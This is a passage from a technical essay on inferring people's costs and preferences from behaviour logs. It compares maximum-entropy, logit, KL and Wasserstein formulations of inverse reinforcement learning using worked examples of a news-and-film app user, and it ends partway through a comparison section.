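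This number comes from the mathematics of constrained optimisation. To maximise entropy while keeping the average number of films fixed, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier θ, a price for each film, and maximises

H(Q) − θ (E_Q[f] − f̂),

where f counts the films in an evening and f̂ is the average in the log. Setting the derivative with respect to each Q(τ) to zero, while keeping the probabilities adding up to one, gives Q(τ) proportional to exp(−θ f(τ)). The cost per film is the multiplier.

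So far, this is a cautious way of describing data, and it doesn't establish that a film has a cost of 0.69 to the woman. If films had no cost, the model would give evenings with no film, one film and two films the same probability, and she would watch an average of seven a week. The model assigns films a cost only because she watches four rather than seven. Dvijotham and Todorov pointed out that nobody had said what decision problem the maximum-entropy method was inverting. They proposed one in which a person incurs a cost for departing from a uniform baseline. This makes the inferred cost a claim about the person, but it also makes the uniform baseline a claim about them.

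### The same choices, opposite preferences

A man who uses the same app opens the news 60 per cent of the time and a film 40 per cent of the time. Taking the ratio of the two probabilities in the formula removes Z and leaves

c(news) − c(film) = λ [ log( P(news) / P(film) ) − log( 0.6 / 0.4 ) ].

With a uniform baseline, the first logarithm is zero, so the inferred cost of news is 0.405λ lower than that of a film. With a baseline of 80 per cent news and 20 per cent films, the first logarithm is 1.386, and the inferred cost of news is 0.981λ higher. An analyst who assumes the uniform baseline therefore concludes that he prefers news, while one who assumes the second baseline concludes that he prefers films. The squared penalty produced a similar reversal, so the problem is not specific to the KL divergence.

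Both models predict that the man opens the news exactly 60 per cent of the time, so no amount of data on his choices under present conditions can distinguish them. Their predictions differ once conditions change. For example, if a redesign of the app made it easier to depart from habit and halved λ, the analyst with the uniform baseline would expect him to open the news 69 per cent of the time, while the other analyst would expect 36 per cent.

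A uniform baseline, which may seem the safest assumption when nothing is known, depends on how the analyst lists the options. If the log separates politics, sport, business and weather but puts all films in one category, treating the five entries as equally likely gives news a baseline of 80 per cent. If the four kinds of news have the same cost for him, the uniform rule then leads to the second conclusion instead of the first.

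Someone who wrongly assumes a uniform baseline recovers c − λ log P instead of c, up to a constant, and so counts the man's habit as part of his preference. This makes no difference for predicting what he will open tomorrow, but it matters a great deal for deciding what he would like the app to offer.

### The link to econometrics

Economists arrived at the same choice probabilities from a different account of why people's behaviour looks random. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two literatures. In a *discrete choice* model, a person always takes the best available option, but its value has a part that the analyst cannot see. On a given evening, option a is worth −c(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) might reflect a friend's recommendation or a headache. If the unseen parts are independent and follow a bell-like distribution with a long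 right tail, the Gumbel distribution, then the person chooses a with probability

exp(−c(a)/σ) / Σ exp(−c(b)/σ),

where the sum is over all the options b and σ measures the spread of the unseen parts. This is the *logit* model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s for single choices and John Rust extended in 1987 to sequences of choices. With σ in place of λ, it is the maximum-entropy formula.

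The same 60 per cent therefore has at least three readings. The man may incur a penalty for departing from a habit, he may have had good reasons for his choice every evening that aren't in the log, or the analyst may be describing his choices with as few assumptions as possible. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and prefer the second reading. They also mention a fourth, in which entropy measures the cost of acquiring information about the options.

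The readings differ on what would change the parameter. Under the habit account, λ is a property of the man, and a redesign of the app might lower it. In the logit model, σ depends on what the analyst can see, so it might fall if the log recorded tiredness, even if the man had not changed. The logit model also usually assumes that the unseen part is independent from one period to the next, which is a weakness because someone with a cold is likely to be tired for a week.

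Economists estimate these models mainly to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely varied the tax much. The study estimated drivers' preferences from their behaviour under that tax and predicted that a lower tax on cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. This prediction depends on the estimated preferences being right, which a good fit to past behaviour does not guarantee.

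### When outcomes depend on chance

The trajectory formula multiplies the probability of every trajectory by exp(−c/λ), whether the outcome came from the person's choice or from luck. This causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the woman can rewatch a film she knows, at a cost of 1, or try an unknown one. With probability 0.1 the unknown film is wonderful and costs her 0. Otherwise it is dreadful and costs her 3. Its average cost is 2.7, so she should rewatch the film she knows. Let λ be 0.2, and let her baseline probability of choosing each film be 0.5.

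The familiar film gets a weight of exp(−1/0.2), or 0.0067. The unknown film gets 0.1 × exp(0) + 0.9 × exp(−3/0.2), or almost exactly 0.1. The baseline odds cancel, and the formula predicts that she chooses the unknown film 94 per cent of the time.

The model lets her choose the distribution over whole trajectories, including outcomes that are really down to chance. She can therefore raise the probability that the unknown film is wonderful from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, for a penalty of λ log 10, or 0.46. This is less than the familiar film's cost of 1. Rawat and Rust call the effect a risk-seeking bias.

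Kappen and colleagues, and Dvijotham and Todorov, assume a controller that sets the probabilities of the next state directly. This is the right model for some systems. A person balancing a tray in a moving train comes close to it, because their muscles can push against the same jolts that disturb the tray. The woman, however, cannot change the probability that a film is good.

The bias also distorts the inferred cost. If the woman in fact weighs average costs, she will almost never try the unknown film. An analyst who uses the trajectory formula and already knows the other two costs can explain this only by inferring that even a wonderful film costs her about 2.3, rather than the true 0. Assigning the dreadful film a higher cost instead would not explain it, because the formula predicts that she will gamble at least 94 per cent of the time however high that cost is.

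The remedy came from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, published in 2010. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness in a person's actions, given what they know when they act:

H_c(π) = E[ −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where the sum is over time steps and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Randomness in how the world responds does not count. The matching control cost charges the woman for changing her choices and gives her no way to change the odds.

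One solves the resulting model backwards from the last step. Let W(s, a) be the total cost she expects if she takes action a in state s, and V(s) the cost she expects from state s before choosing, including the control cost. Then

W(s, a) = c(s) + E[ V(s′) | s, a ],

V(s) = −λ log Σ P(a|s) exp(−W(s, a)/λ),

where s′ is the next state and P(a|s) is her baseline probability of each action. The first line takes an ordinary average over chance. The second has the same form as the minimum cost derived earlier, but applies it only where she makes a choice. Her policy is

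π(a|s) = P(a|s) exp( −[W(s, a) − V(s)]/λ ).

In the example, the weights are now exp(−1/0.2) for the familiar film and exp(−2.7/0.2) for the unknown one, so she chooses the unknown film about 0.02 per cent of the time.

The causal and trajectory formulas agree when each action has only one possible outcome. Rawat and Rust show that, with a uniform baseline, the causal model also matches the economists' logit model for sequences of choices. They match because the decision-maker in the logit model also averages over whatever she cannot control.

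Wang and colleagues cite the 2008 and 2010 papers together as one method and reweight whole trajectories. In their data, much of what happens to a user is chance to the user, including which posts friends write and whether a new programme is any good. Their KL version assumes that users can change all of it by accepting a penalty. The costs it recovers may therefore be wrong even if the baseline is right and users optimise the objective exactly.

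### Fitting the cost to a log

The standard way to estimate θ is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the cost that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Leaving out terms that do not depend on θ, the average log-likelihood of the trajectories τᵢ in the log is

ℓ(θ) = −(1/λ) · average of c(τᵢ) − log Z.

When the cost is a weighted sum of features, c(τ) = θ·f(τ), the gradient is

∂ℓ/∂θ = (1/λ) ( E_{Q_θ}[f] − average of f(τᵢ) ).

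This is the difference between the expected features under the model and those in the log. If the model predicts more films than the woman watched, the analyst raises the cost of a film. In the example with four films a week, a uniform baseline and λ = 1, the model predicts 1 film per evening at a cost of zero, compared with 0.57 in the log. It predicts 0.68 at a cost of 0.5 and matches the log at a cost of 0.69.

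At that point the model satisfies the condition that the entropy argument started from, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same answer. For costs of this form, any local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so a search can't get stuck at a worse solution. This is no longer guaranteed when a neural network represents the cost, as in Wang and colleagues, although the gradient has the same structure.

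The first term in the gradient is hard to compute because the expectation under the model requires Z, a sum over every possible trajectory. The television service had 436 programmes, so even a sequence of ten choices has about 10²⁶ possibilities.

The sum is manageable if the states are few enough to list and the dynamics are known. For the causal model, a backward pass computes V and the policy, and a forward pass computes how often the policy visits each state. The analyst then adjusts θ and repeats both passes, so each small improvement to the estimated cost function requires solving the forward problem again.

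Dvijotham and Todorov found a way round this for KL control. Instead of the cost, they estimate v(x), the lowest total cost from state x onwards, with λ = 1. The probability of moving from x to x′ is then proportional to p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)), where p is the baseline, so the normalising sum covers only the states reachable in one step. Once v is known, the cost of a state follows from

q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)).

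On a grid with obstacles, this method gave the same result as the maximum-entropy method about twenty times faster. The test used the exact frequencies of visits to each state, equivalent to an infinitely long log, so it measured speed and provides little evidence of how well the method works with scarce data. The method also needs a known p and assumes the person can set the odds of the next state.

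The remaining option is to estimate Z from samples. One can draw trajectories from the baseline and average exp(−c/λ), but this fails when low-cost trajectories are rare. If one baseline evening in 10,000 has cost 0 and all the others have cost 3, the rare evening accounts for nearly all of Z at λ = 0.2. A sample of 1,000 evenings has about a 90% chance of containing no such evening, in which case the estimate is more than 300 times too small.

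*Importance sampling* draws trajectories from some other policy and weights each one to correct for the difference. Boularias and colleagues noticed that the dynamics cancel in these weights, because the same dynamics produce trajectories under both the baseline and the sampling policy. An analyst who can run the system, or a simulation of it, therefore doesn't need to know the dynamics. In a test on a 50-by-50 grid with ten demonstrations, this method learned a reward similar to the true one, while a maximum-entropy method that had to estimate the dynamics first failed to recover the high reward at the goal. However, both methods reweight the random outcomes of actions as well as the choice of actions, and actions in that grid failed 30 per cent of the time.

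### Learned samplers and adversarial training

Importance sampling works best when the sampling distribution is close to Q_θ, but Q_θ changes whenever the analyst adjusts the cost. *Guided cost learning*, a 2016 method by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, therefore trains the sampler alongside the cost. Rawat and Rust describe two alternating updates. The first adjusts the cost, a neural network, using weighted samples from the current sampler. The second runs a few steps of reinforcement learning to bring the sampler closer to the behaviour that the new cost favours. Stopping before the sampler reaches the optimum avoids solving the forward problem completely for every candidate cost. This made the maximum-entropy approach usable for tasks with continuous movements.

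The procedure resembles a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, in which a generator produces imitations and a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. In follow-up work that Wang and colleagues summarise, Finn and others showed that the two are equivalent if the discriminator has a particular form. Let R(τ) be the probability that the sampler produces trajectory τ. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that τ is real must be

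D_θ(τ) = Q_θ(τ) / ( Q_θ(τ) + R(τ) ).

Everything in this expression is known except the cost and the normalising constant, so training the discriminator fits the cost. In the example of the man with the app, if the sampler produces films half the time, the discriminator's value for a film is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 0.44. This corresponds to odds of 0.8 to one, and multiplying those odds by the sampler's 0.5 recovers the man's 40 per cent. The formula then gives the cost, if the analyst knows the baseline.

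*Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon also introduced in 2016, drops this special form. Its discriminator can be any function that separates the person's state-action pairs from those of a learned policy, and the policy is trained to make the two harder to separate. If training fully succeeds, they are indistinguishable and the discriminator returns one half for every pair. In the example of the man with the app, the policy then reproduces his behaviour, but the discriminator contains no usable cost, because it gives a film and a news story the same score even though he opens one more often than the other.

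Stopping training early does not solve the problem, because until training ends the discriminator mainly reflects what the current policy does too often or too rarely, which depends on the dynamics. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The policy from GAIL then failed completely, but the ant learned to crawl using a reward from a related method designed to separate reward from dynamics. GAIL suits a company that wants to simulate its present users in its present app, but it cannot provide the cost that Wang and colleagues are looking for.

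Wang and colleagues say little about how they fitted their KL version, except that GANs can solve the problem. If they used a learned sampler such as a GAN, their results depend on how well they trained it as well as on the KL divergence.

### Routes in Google Maps

According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is a 2024 study by Barnes and colleagues at Google Maps. The study used 110 million trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, which involve traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The reward function had 360 million parameters, and recommendations based on it improved what the study calls global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

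Route choice suits these methods well because the dynamics are largely known (turning left leads to the street on the left) and chance matters less than in many other tasks, though traffic still varies. The study shows that such methods can work at a very large scale and that the rewards they infer are useful for recommending routes.

Whether the reward describes what drivers want depends partly on what "quality" means, which Rawat and Rust do not explain. If it means matching the route the driver took, the improvement is in prediction, and a reward that mixes in drivers' habits will do as well as one that separates them out. If it means something like shorter journeys, drivers benefit, but a reward could produce that benefit without being the one that guided their choices. Drivers also could not check 360 million parameters as they could a short statement of their own costs.

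Some of the drivers in such data were probably following a route that Google Maps had suggested, so the natural baseline for them is to accept the suggestion. If we instead treated all routes as equally likely beforehand, we would interpret their compliance as a preference for the roads that the app already recommends.

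## The Wasserstein formulation

The KL divergence does not depend on how far apart two trajectories are. Suppose that by default the woman with the news and film app stops watching at midnight every night. If she began stopping at ten to twelve, the divergence from her baseline would be infinite, as it would be if she stopped at nine. Wang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, because training with the KL divergence becomes unreliable when the observed and predicted distributions do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance from her baseline would be ten minutes in the first case and three hours in the second.

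### Moving probability over a distance

Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture the two distributions as piles of dirt. The Wasserstein distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where moving some dirt takes work equal to the amount times the distance. In symbols,

W(Q, P) = min E_Π[ d(τ₀, τ) ],

where the minimum is over all transport plans Π. A *transport plan* is a joint distribution of pairs (τ₀, τ) in which τ₀ follows P and τ follows Q. It specifies how much probability goes from each baseline trajectory to each new one. The *ground metric*, d, is the distance between two single trajectories.

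Suppose the woman watches for two hours on 80 per cent of evenings and not at all on the other 20 per cent. She then changes to two hours on 50 per cent, one hour on 30 per cent and nothing on 20 per cent. The plan that takes the least work cuts an hour of viewing from 30 per cent of evenings, so the distance is 0.3 hours. Another plan could turn her evenings without viewing into one-hour evenings and cut some two-hour evenings to nothing to replace them, but that would take 0.7 hours of work for the same result.

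The ground metric is a modelling choice. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* with an example where the best plan between two fixed distributions changes with the metric. Hours of viewing have an obvious metric, but it is less obvious whether a documentary is closer to a film or to the news. Wang and colleagues treat a trajectory as a list of K numbers and use the Euclidean distance between two lists. They do not explain how they turned a choice among 436 television programmes into such numbers. If they used catalogue numbers, programme 12 would be closer to programme 13 than to programme 200, regardless of their content.

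### The critic

There is a second way to compute the same distance, which needs no transport plan. It uses a *critic*, a function f that gives each trajectory a score, with the restriction that the scores of two trajectories never differ by more than the distance between them. Then

W(Q, P) = max ( E_P[f(τ)] − E_Q[f(τ)] ),

where the maximum is over all such functions. In the example, let the critic's score be the number of hours watched. The average score is 1.6 at baseline and 1.3 after the change, and the difference is again 0.3.

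Moving some probability over a distance d can change its score by at most d, so no critic can produce a difference larger than the work in any plan. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the largest difference a critic can produce equals the least work in any plan. Kuhn and colleagues compare the scores to the prices of a contractor who buys dirt in one place and sells it in another. The contractor maximises profit but can't add more to the price than it would cost the owner to move the dirt.

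The critic form is popular in machine learning because f can be a neural network trained on samples from the two distributions. Searching directly for the best plan between large sets of trajectories is much slower.

### Each baseline trajectory moves separately

With the Wasserstein distance as the control cost, the person chooses the Q that minimises

E_Q[c(τ)] + λ W(Q, P).

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues describes the solution when P consists of n recorded baseline trajectories, each with probability 1/n. The best Q also consists of n trajectories with probability 1/n. Each of them comes from one baseline trajectory τ₀, which moves to the τ that minimises

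c(τ) + λ d(τ₀, τ).

To prove this, note that the person is free to choose any Q. Choosing a Q and then the cheapest plan from P to Q is therefore the same as choosing a plan that starts from P and may end anywhere. The total cost of a plan is E_Π[c(τ) + λ d(τ₀, τ)]. For a given τ₀, the plan could split the probability between several destinations, but an average over destinations is never lower than the lowest value among them. The person loses nothing by sending all the probability from τ₀ to the best destination. Doing this for every τ₀ separately gives the lowest possible total,

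E_P[ min { c(τ) + λ d(τ₀, τ) } ],

with the minimum over τ.

This argument works for any P. A finite list of baseline trajectories matters only for computation, where it lets a computer solve n separate problems, although Wang and colleagues present it as a condition for the result. Their proof also assumes that each baseline trajectory has a single destination, which is the step that needs an argument.

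*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves the general version under a technical condition that lets one minimise inside the average. *Distributionally robust optimisation* is a way to make decisions that hold up when the data are somewhat wrong. The decision-maker imagines an adversary who shifts the data to raise the loss. In one version the adversary can shift the distribution only within a fixed Wasserstein distance, and in another the adversary incurs a penalty for distance. If the loss is −c, the adversary with the penalty faces the same problem as the woman with the app. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) already used the penalty version, with a separate maximisation for each data point. Wang and colleagues, who called their mass transport equation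 novel a year later, added its use as a model of a person.

Work on robust optimisation also shows that the best Q may not exist. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives a case in which a sequence of distributions gets closer and closer to the worst possible loss, but no distribution attains it. In the model of a person, this happens if making some change larger always increases its net benefit slightly. A limit on how far a trajectory can move, such as the length of an evening, usually removes the problem.

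A more serious difficulty appears when there are only a few options. Suppose a film evening costs 7 and a news evening costs 5, as before, with films on 80 per cent of evenings at baseline and the two kinds of evening one unit apart. Keeping a film evening costs 7, and turning it into a news evening costs 5 + λ. With λ = 3 the woman changes nothing, and with λ = 1 she gives up films altogether. A log with films on 60 per cent of evenings fits neither prediction. The model can produce a share between 0 and 80 per cent only at λ = 2, where she is indifferent. She faces the same choice on every evening that starts out the same, so apart from ties, all the variety in predicted behaviour must come from the baseline.

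Like the exponential formula, the Wasserstein model also lets the woman choose her luck, at a price that here depends on distance.

### An hour's more sleep

Let x be how many hours earlier than usual the woman goes to bed. Her baseline is x = 0, and an hour earlier would be ideal. Suppose the cost is

c(x) = (θ/2)(x − 1)²,

where θ sets how much it matters to her to be close to the ideal, and let d(0, x) = |x|. She minimises

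(θ/2)(x − 1)² + λ|x|.

Going to bed later than usual raises both terms. For x above zero, the derivative is θ(x − 1) + λ, which is zero at

x = 1 − λ/θ.

This is positive only if θ is greater than λ. Otherwise even the first minute of change would raise her total cost, so she keeps her usual bedtime.

With λ = 1 and θ = 4, she goes to bed 0.75 hours (45 minutes) earlier, and her total cost falls from 2 to 0.875. With θ = 0.5, she doesn't move her bedtime at all, although she would prefer the earlier one if changing were free.

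As with the KL divergence, behaviour determines only the ratio of the cost to λ, and here the 45 minutes imply that θ/λ is 4. The value of λ also depends on the units of the ground metric. A λ of 1 per hour is 1/60 per minute, so an analyst who switches from hours to minutes but keeps λ at 1 will infer a cost 60 times as large.

Even the ratio is recoverable only because the analyst assumed a quadratic cost. Without that assumption, the move to 0.75 shows that the cost is falling at exactly λ per hour at that point, and gives an inequality for every other bedtime she could have chosen. A cost function represented by a neural network could take many different shapes and still satisfy these conditions.

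### Costs that leave behaviour unchanged

The woman with θ = 0.5 belongs to a much larger group of people who stay at τ₀. A person stays whenever no alternative lowers the cost by more than λ per unit of distance. If the cost changes by less than λ per unit of distance everywhere, nobody moves from any baseline trajectory, and the predicted distribution is P.

A result from Kuhn and colleagues gives the same conclusion for whole distributions. If a cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, its averages under P and Q differ by at most L·W(Q, P). Moving from P to Q can therefore lower the average cost by at most L·W(Q, P), but it adds a control cost of λ·W(Q, P). When L is less than λ, any move away from P raises the total cost.

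All these costs, which include zero and costs that express opposite preferences, predict the same behaviour. With λ = 1, one person might gain 0.9 from each hour of earlier sleep and another might lose 0.9, yet both keep their usual bedtime. More data would not distinguish them, because their logs are identical. People may really behave this way, since many of us put up with small annoyances that we could remove with some effort. But a log of unchanged habits then supports only the conclusion that the person's preferences are weak compared with λ.

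When people do move, the inferred cost still depends on the ground metric. Suppose λ = 1 and the woman switches from films to news, though she could have switched to documentaries. Since news was the better choice,

c(documentary) − c(news) ≥ d(film, news) − d(film, documentary).

If the news is 3 units from a film and a documentary is 1 unit from it, the news must have a cost at least 2 lower than the documentary. If the two distances are swapped, the documentary could have a cost up to 2 lower than the news. An analyst who thinks of documentaries as a kind of film may therefore infer a strong preference for the news over documentaries, while an analyst who groups them differently would not.

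Using the woman's own log as the baseline left the cost little to explain under the squared penalty, and it leaves nothing to explain here. Once she has moved to her best trajectory, she has no reason to move again. If a further move were worthwhile, going there directly from τ₀ would have been better still, because a direct route is never longer than one with a stop. For example, with θ = 4 she stays at x = 0.75 if she starts there. When the log serves as P, a model with her true cost and a model with zero cost therefore both reproduce it perfectly.

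### Fitting the cost with a critic

To estimate the cost, Wang and colleagues choose the θ that minimises the Wasserstein distance between the log and Q_θ. In critic form, the problem is

min over θ of max over f ( average of f over the log − average of f over the moved trajectories ).

Training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm moves every baseline trajectory to its best destination under the current cost. It then adjusts the critic to separate the moved trajectories from the recorded ones, and adjusts the cost to bring the moved trajectories' scores closer to those of the recorded ones.

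This resembles a Wasserstein GAN, a GAN with a critic as its discriminator, except that the cost and the baseline trajectories replace the generator.

Suppose the log shows the woman going to bed 0.9 hours early, and the current θ is 4, with λ = 1. The predicted change is 0.75 hours. A critic with f(x) = x gives a distance of 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. Since the recorded behaviour scores higher than the prediction, θ should change to increase the predicted x. The prediction matches the log at θ = 10.

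The limit on the critic's slope is hard to enforce in a neural network. Early Wasserstein GANs kept every weight below a fixed bound. Xiao, Farajtabar and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Learning of Deep Generative Point Process Models*, got poor results this way and showed that even a network with one neuron can exceed the slope limit while its weight stays within bounds. They instead compared pairs of real and generated sequences, divided the difference in score by the distance between the two, and penalised any departure of this ratio from one. The penalty applies only to the pairs they sampled, so it enforces the limit only approximately. If the critic's slope exceeds one, its estimate can exceed the true distance.

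### How a moved trajectory responds to the cost

Adjusting the cost requires the derivative of the moved trajectory τ* with respect to θ. When the cost is a neural network, τ* has no explicit formula, but *implicit differentiation* gives the derivative from the condition that τ* satisfies.

Let g(θ, τ) = c(τ) + λ d(τ₀, τ), where c depends on θ. At the minimum, the derivative of g with respect to τ is zero. If θ changes slightly, τ* has to move so that this derivative remains zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to θ gives

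∂²g/∂θ∂τ + (∂²g/∂τ²) · dτ*/dθ = 0,

and therefore

dτ*/dθ = −[∂²g/∂τ²]⁻¹ ∂²g/∂θ∂τ.

For a trajectory with K numbers, ∂²g/∂τ² is a K-by-K matrix, the *Hessian*, which describes how sharply g curves in each direction. In the sleep example, with θ = 4 and λ = 1, the curvature is θ = 4 and the mixed derivative is x − 1 = −0.25. The derivative of the optimal x with respect to θ is therefore 0.25/4 = 0.0625, so raising θ by a small amount makes her go to bed earlier by 0.0625 times that amount. Differentiating 1 − λ/θ directly gives λ/θ², which is also 0.0625.

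This is Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues. They derive it from Lemma 3 in their appendix, which leaves out the minus sign and whose proof has the wrong second derivative in one term. Gould, Fernando and colleagues had already proved the lemma correctly in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (2016). Without the minus sign, an analyst whose model predicts too small a change would lower θ and make the prediction worse. The theorem in the main text has the right sign, so the omission may be only a slip in writing up.

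Gould and colleagues also point out that one can invert the Hessian once and reuse the inverse for every parameter. This helps when the cost network has thousands of weights, though each trajectory still requires a new inverse whenever the cost changes.

The formula fails for a person who stays at the baseline. With θ = 0.5, the woman's best choice is x = 0, where |x| has a kink, so g has no derivative at the minimum. Nearby values of θ also leave her at zero, so the true derivative of her choice with respect to θ is 0. If we ignored the kink and used a curvature of 0.5 and a mixed derivative of −1, the formula would give 2. The norm that Wang and colleagues use has the same kink at every baseline trajectory, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover anyone who stays at the baseline.

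A derivative of zero can also stop the training. Suppose the logged change is 0.75 and training starts at θ = 0.5. The critic scores larger values of x higher, but small changes in θ leave the prediction at zero, so the derivative doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower θ. A neural network whose initial cost is nearly flat has this problem for every trajectory. Wang and colleagues adopted the Wasserstein distance to avoid unreliable training, and it does give the critic a useful signal when distributions don't overlap. That signal can still fail to update the cost, because small changes in the cost may not change the person's predicted behaviour.

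Starting with a steeper cost, or with a smaller λ, would avoid this. Another option is to replace |x| with x²/2 in the control cost. The woman then chooses

x = θ/(θ + λ),

which is 0.8 for θ = 4 and 0.33 for θ = 0.5, so even a weak preference changes her bedtime. Each baseline trajectory still moves separately, because the proof in Zhang and colleagues allows any transport cost. The squared distance also adds curvature: with a smooth cost and a large enough λ, the problem for each trajectory has a single solution that is easy to find. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* relies on this property. But the change also alters the claim about the person, since the first few minutes of a new habit would now be almost free. Ease of training is no evidence that people are like that.

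### Flat directions and ties

Even for a person who moves, the formula requires an invertible Hessian. The ordinary norm is linear along the direction of the move, so any curvature in that direction has to come from the cost. If the cost of an evening fell by θ for each extra hour of sleep, up to some limit, the curvature would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The woman would then keep her bedtime if θ is below λ and move it to the limit if θ is above λ. If the two are equal, every bedtime in between is equally good.

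Ties can occur with curved costs too. Suppose she could make up an hour's sleep just as well by getting up later, and let negative values of x stand for this. With θ = 4 and λ = 1 she then has two best choices, 0.75 and −0.75. A tiny change in the cost that favours getting up later makes the prediction jump from 0.75 to −0.75, so the prediction has no derivative at the tie.

Gould and colleagues note that the formula holds at any point where the first derivative is zero and the Hessian is invertible, including a maximum. One of their examples is the function θy⁴ + 2θ²y³ − 12y². At θ = 1 it has a maximum at y = 0 and two minima, one near 1.8 and a much lower one near −3.3. The formula gives a derivative at all three points. They advise anyone training with such a function to make sure successive steps follow the same solution.

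This is a risk with a neural-network cost, because finding the overall minimum of a general non-convex function is computationally intractable. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) warns that a search that requires only a zero first derivative may stop at a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. The analyst would then fit the cost as if the woman had chosen an evening that she could easily have improved. According to *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (2025), there is no complete general treatment of non-convex inner problems that may have several solutions.

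In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) solve one important case, in which the tied solutions form a smooth connected set such as a circle. They select the solution that is best for the outer problem, which here would mean the one that fits the log best. If only one solution is best for every parameter value near θ, the outer objective has a derivative. One can compute it with a *pseudoinverse*, which inverts the Hessian only in the directions that lead off the set. If two solutions tie in the outer problem as well, the objective may have a kink. In one of their examples, the selected point switches between opposite sides of a circle infinitely often as θ approaches zero, with a kink at each switch.

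Testing a cost by its best-fitting solution makes the test easy to pass. In the example with film and news evenings one unit apart, a cost difference of exactly λ makes the woman indifferent about changing any film evening. An analyst free to break these ties could match a log with films on 30, 60 or 75 per cent of evenings. The estimated cost difference would be λ in every case, so it would depend almost not at all on the log.

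### Distances between event sequences

Ordinary vector distances compare lists of the same length, but the woman may open the app twice one evening and three times the next. Xiao and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the 2018 paper, define a distance for such sequences. Suppose both fall in a window from time 0 to time T, with openings at t₁ < … < tₙ in the shorter sequence and s₁ < … < sₘ in the longer one. The distance is

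|t₁ − s₁| + … + |tₙ − sₙ| + (T − sₙ₊₁) + … + (T − sₘ).

The distance is the sum of the time gaps between openings paired in order, plus the time from each leftover opening to the end of the window. This is equivalent to padding the shorter sequence with openings at time T. No other pairing gives a smaller total, because uncrossing two crossed pairs never increases it. The short formula in the main text of Xiao and colleagues' paper has misprints in the leftover terms, but their appendix gives the version above.

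A window from six in the evening until midnight has T = 6. If the woman opens the app at seven and nine one evening, and at eight, nine and eleven the next, the distance between the evenings is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 hours. This is also the area between the two curves that count her openings so far each evening, which differ by one from seven to eight and from eleven to midnight.

The number of openings can change without a jump in this distance, because an opening adds less and less to the distance as it slides towards midnight and disappears at the end of the window. This suits a method that moves trajectories in small steps, provided the cost also changes smoothly as an opening disappears.

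However, the distance is an odd measure of effort. Adding an opening at seven o'clock to an evening without any counts as 5 hours of change, while adding one at ten to twelve counts as 10 minutes. If λ multiplies this distance, the model treats late-night openings as the easiest to add or give up, though they may be the ones the woman struggles with. Moving the end of the window to two in the morning would change both figures. The distance also ignores what she opens, since it uses only times. Xiao and colleagues leave events with types, such as films and news, to future work.

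Xiao and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to fit models of event times, without any cost function. On four sets of real data, covering hospital visits, online memes, academic citations and share trades, their model matched the average rate of events over time better than four models fitted by maximum likelihood. For the hospital visits, its error was 0.122, against 0.150 for the best alternative. On simulated data, the maximum-likelihood model with the correct form usually did best. Xiao and colleagues write that the Wasserstein model did better whenever the form was unknown, but on sequences from a Hawkes process its error in the average rate was 0.860, against 0.414 for a neural network fitted by maximum likelihood. This exception is relevant to Wang and colleagues, who name the Hawkes process as a typical source of baseline behaviour.

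All these estimates also depend on having enough trajectories. Even with the correct cost function, there would be some distance between the log and the predicted sample, because both are finite. *Wasserstein convergence rates for empirical measures of point processes* (2026) derives bounds on this sampling error for event sequences and suggests using them to assess models like Xiao and colleagues'. For trajectories described by m numbers, Kuhn and colleagues report that the error in general shrinks no faster than N^(−1/m), where N is the number of trajectories. With ten numbers per trajectory, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. The television log used by Wang and colleagues has about 340 events per viewer, enough for 34 trajectories of ten events each.

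## How the two formulations compare, in theory and on data

Suppose that the news and film app has many users who, without optimising anything, would go to bed at eleven on average, with a standard deviation of one hour. Let x be how many hours before eleven someone goes to bed, so that the baseline is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ten o'clock would be ideal for everyone, and the cost is the one from the earlier bedtime example,

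c(x) = (θ/2)(x − 1)²,

with θ/λ = 4. The KL and Wasserstein formulations agree closely on the average bedtime that follows from this cost. They disagree about almost everything else.

### Two predictions from one cost

The KL formula multiplies the baseline density, which is proportional to exp(−x²/2), by exp(−2(x − 1)²). The product is proportional to exp(−2.5(x − 0.8)²), a normal density with mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. The average bedtime is now twelve minutes past ten, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes, and about 4 per cent of users still go to bed after eleven.

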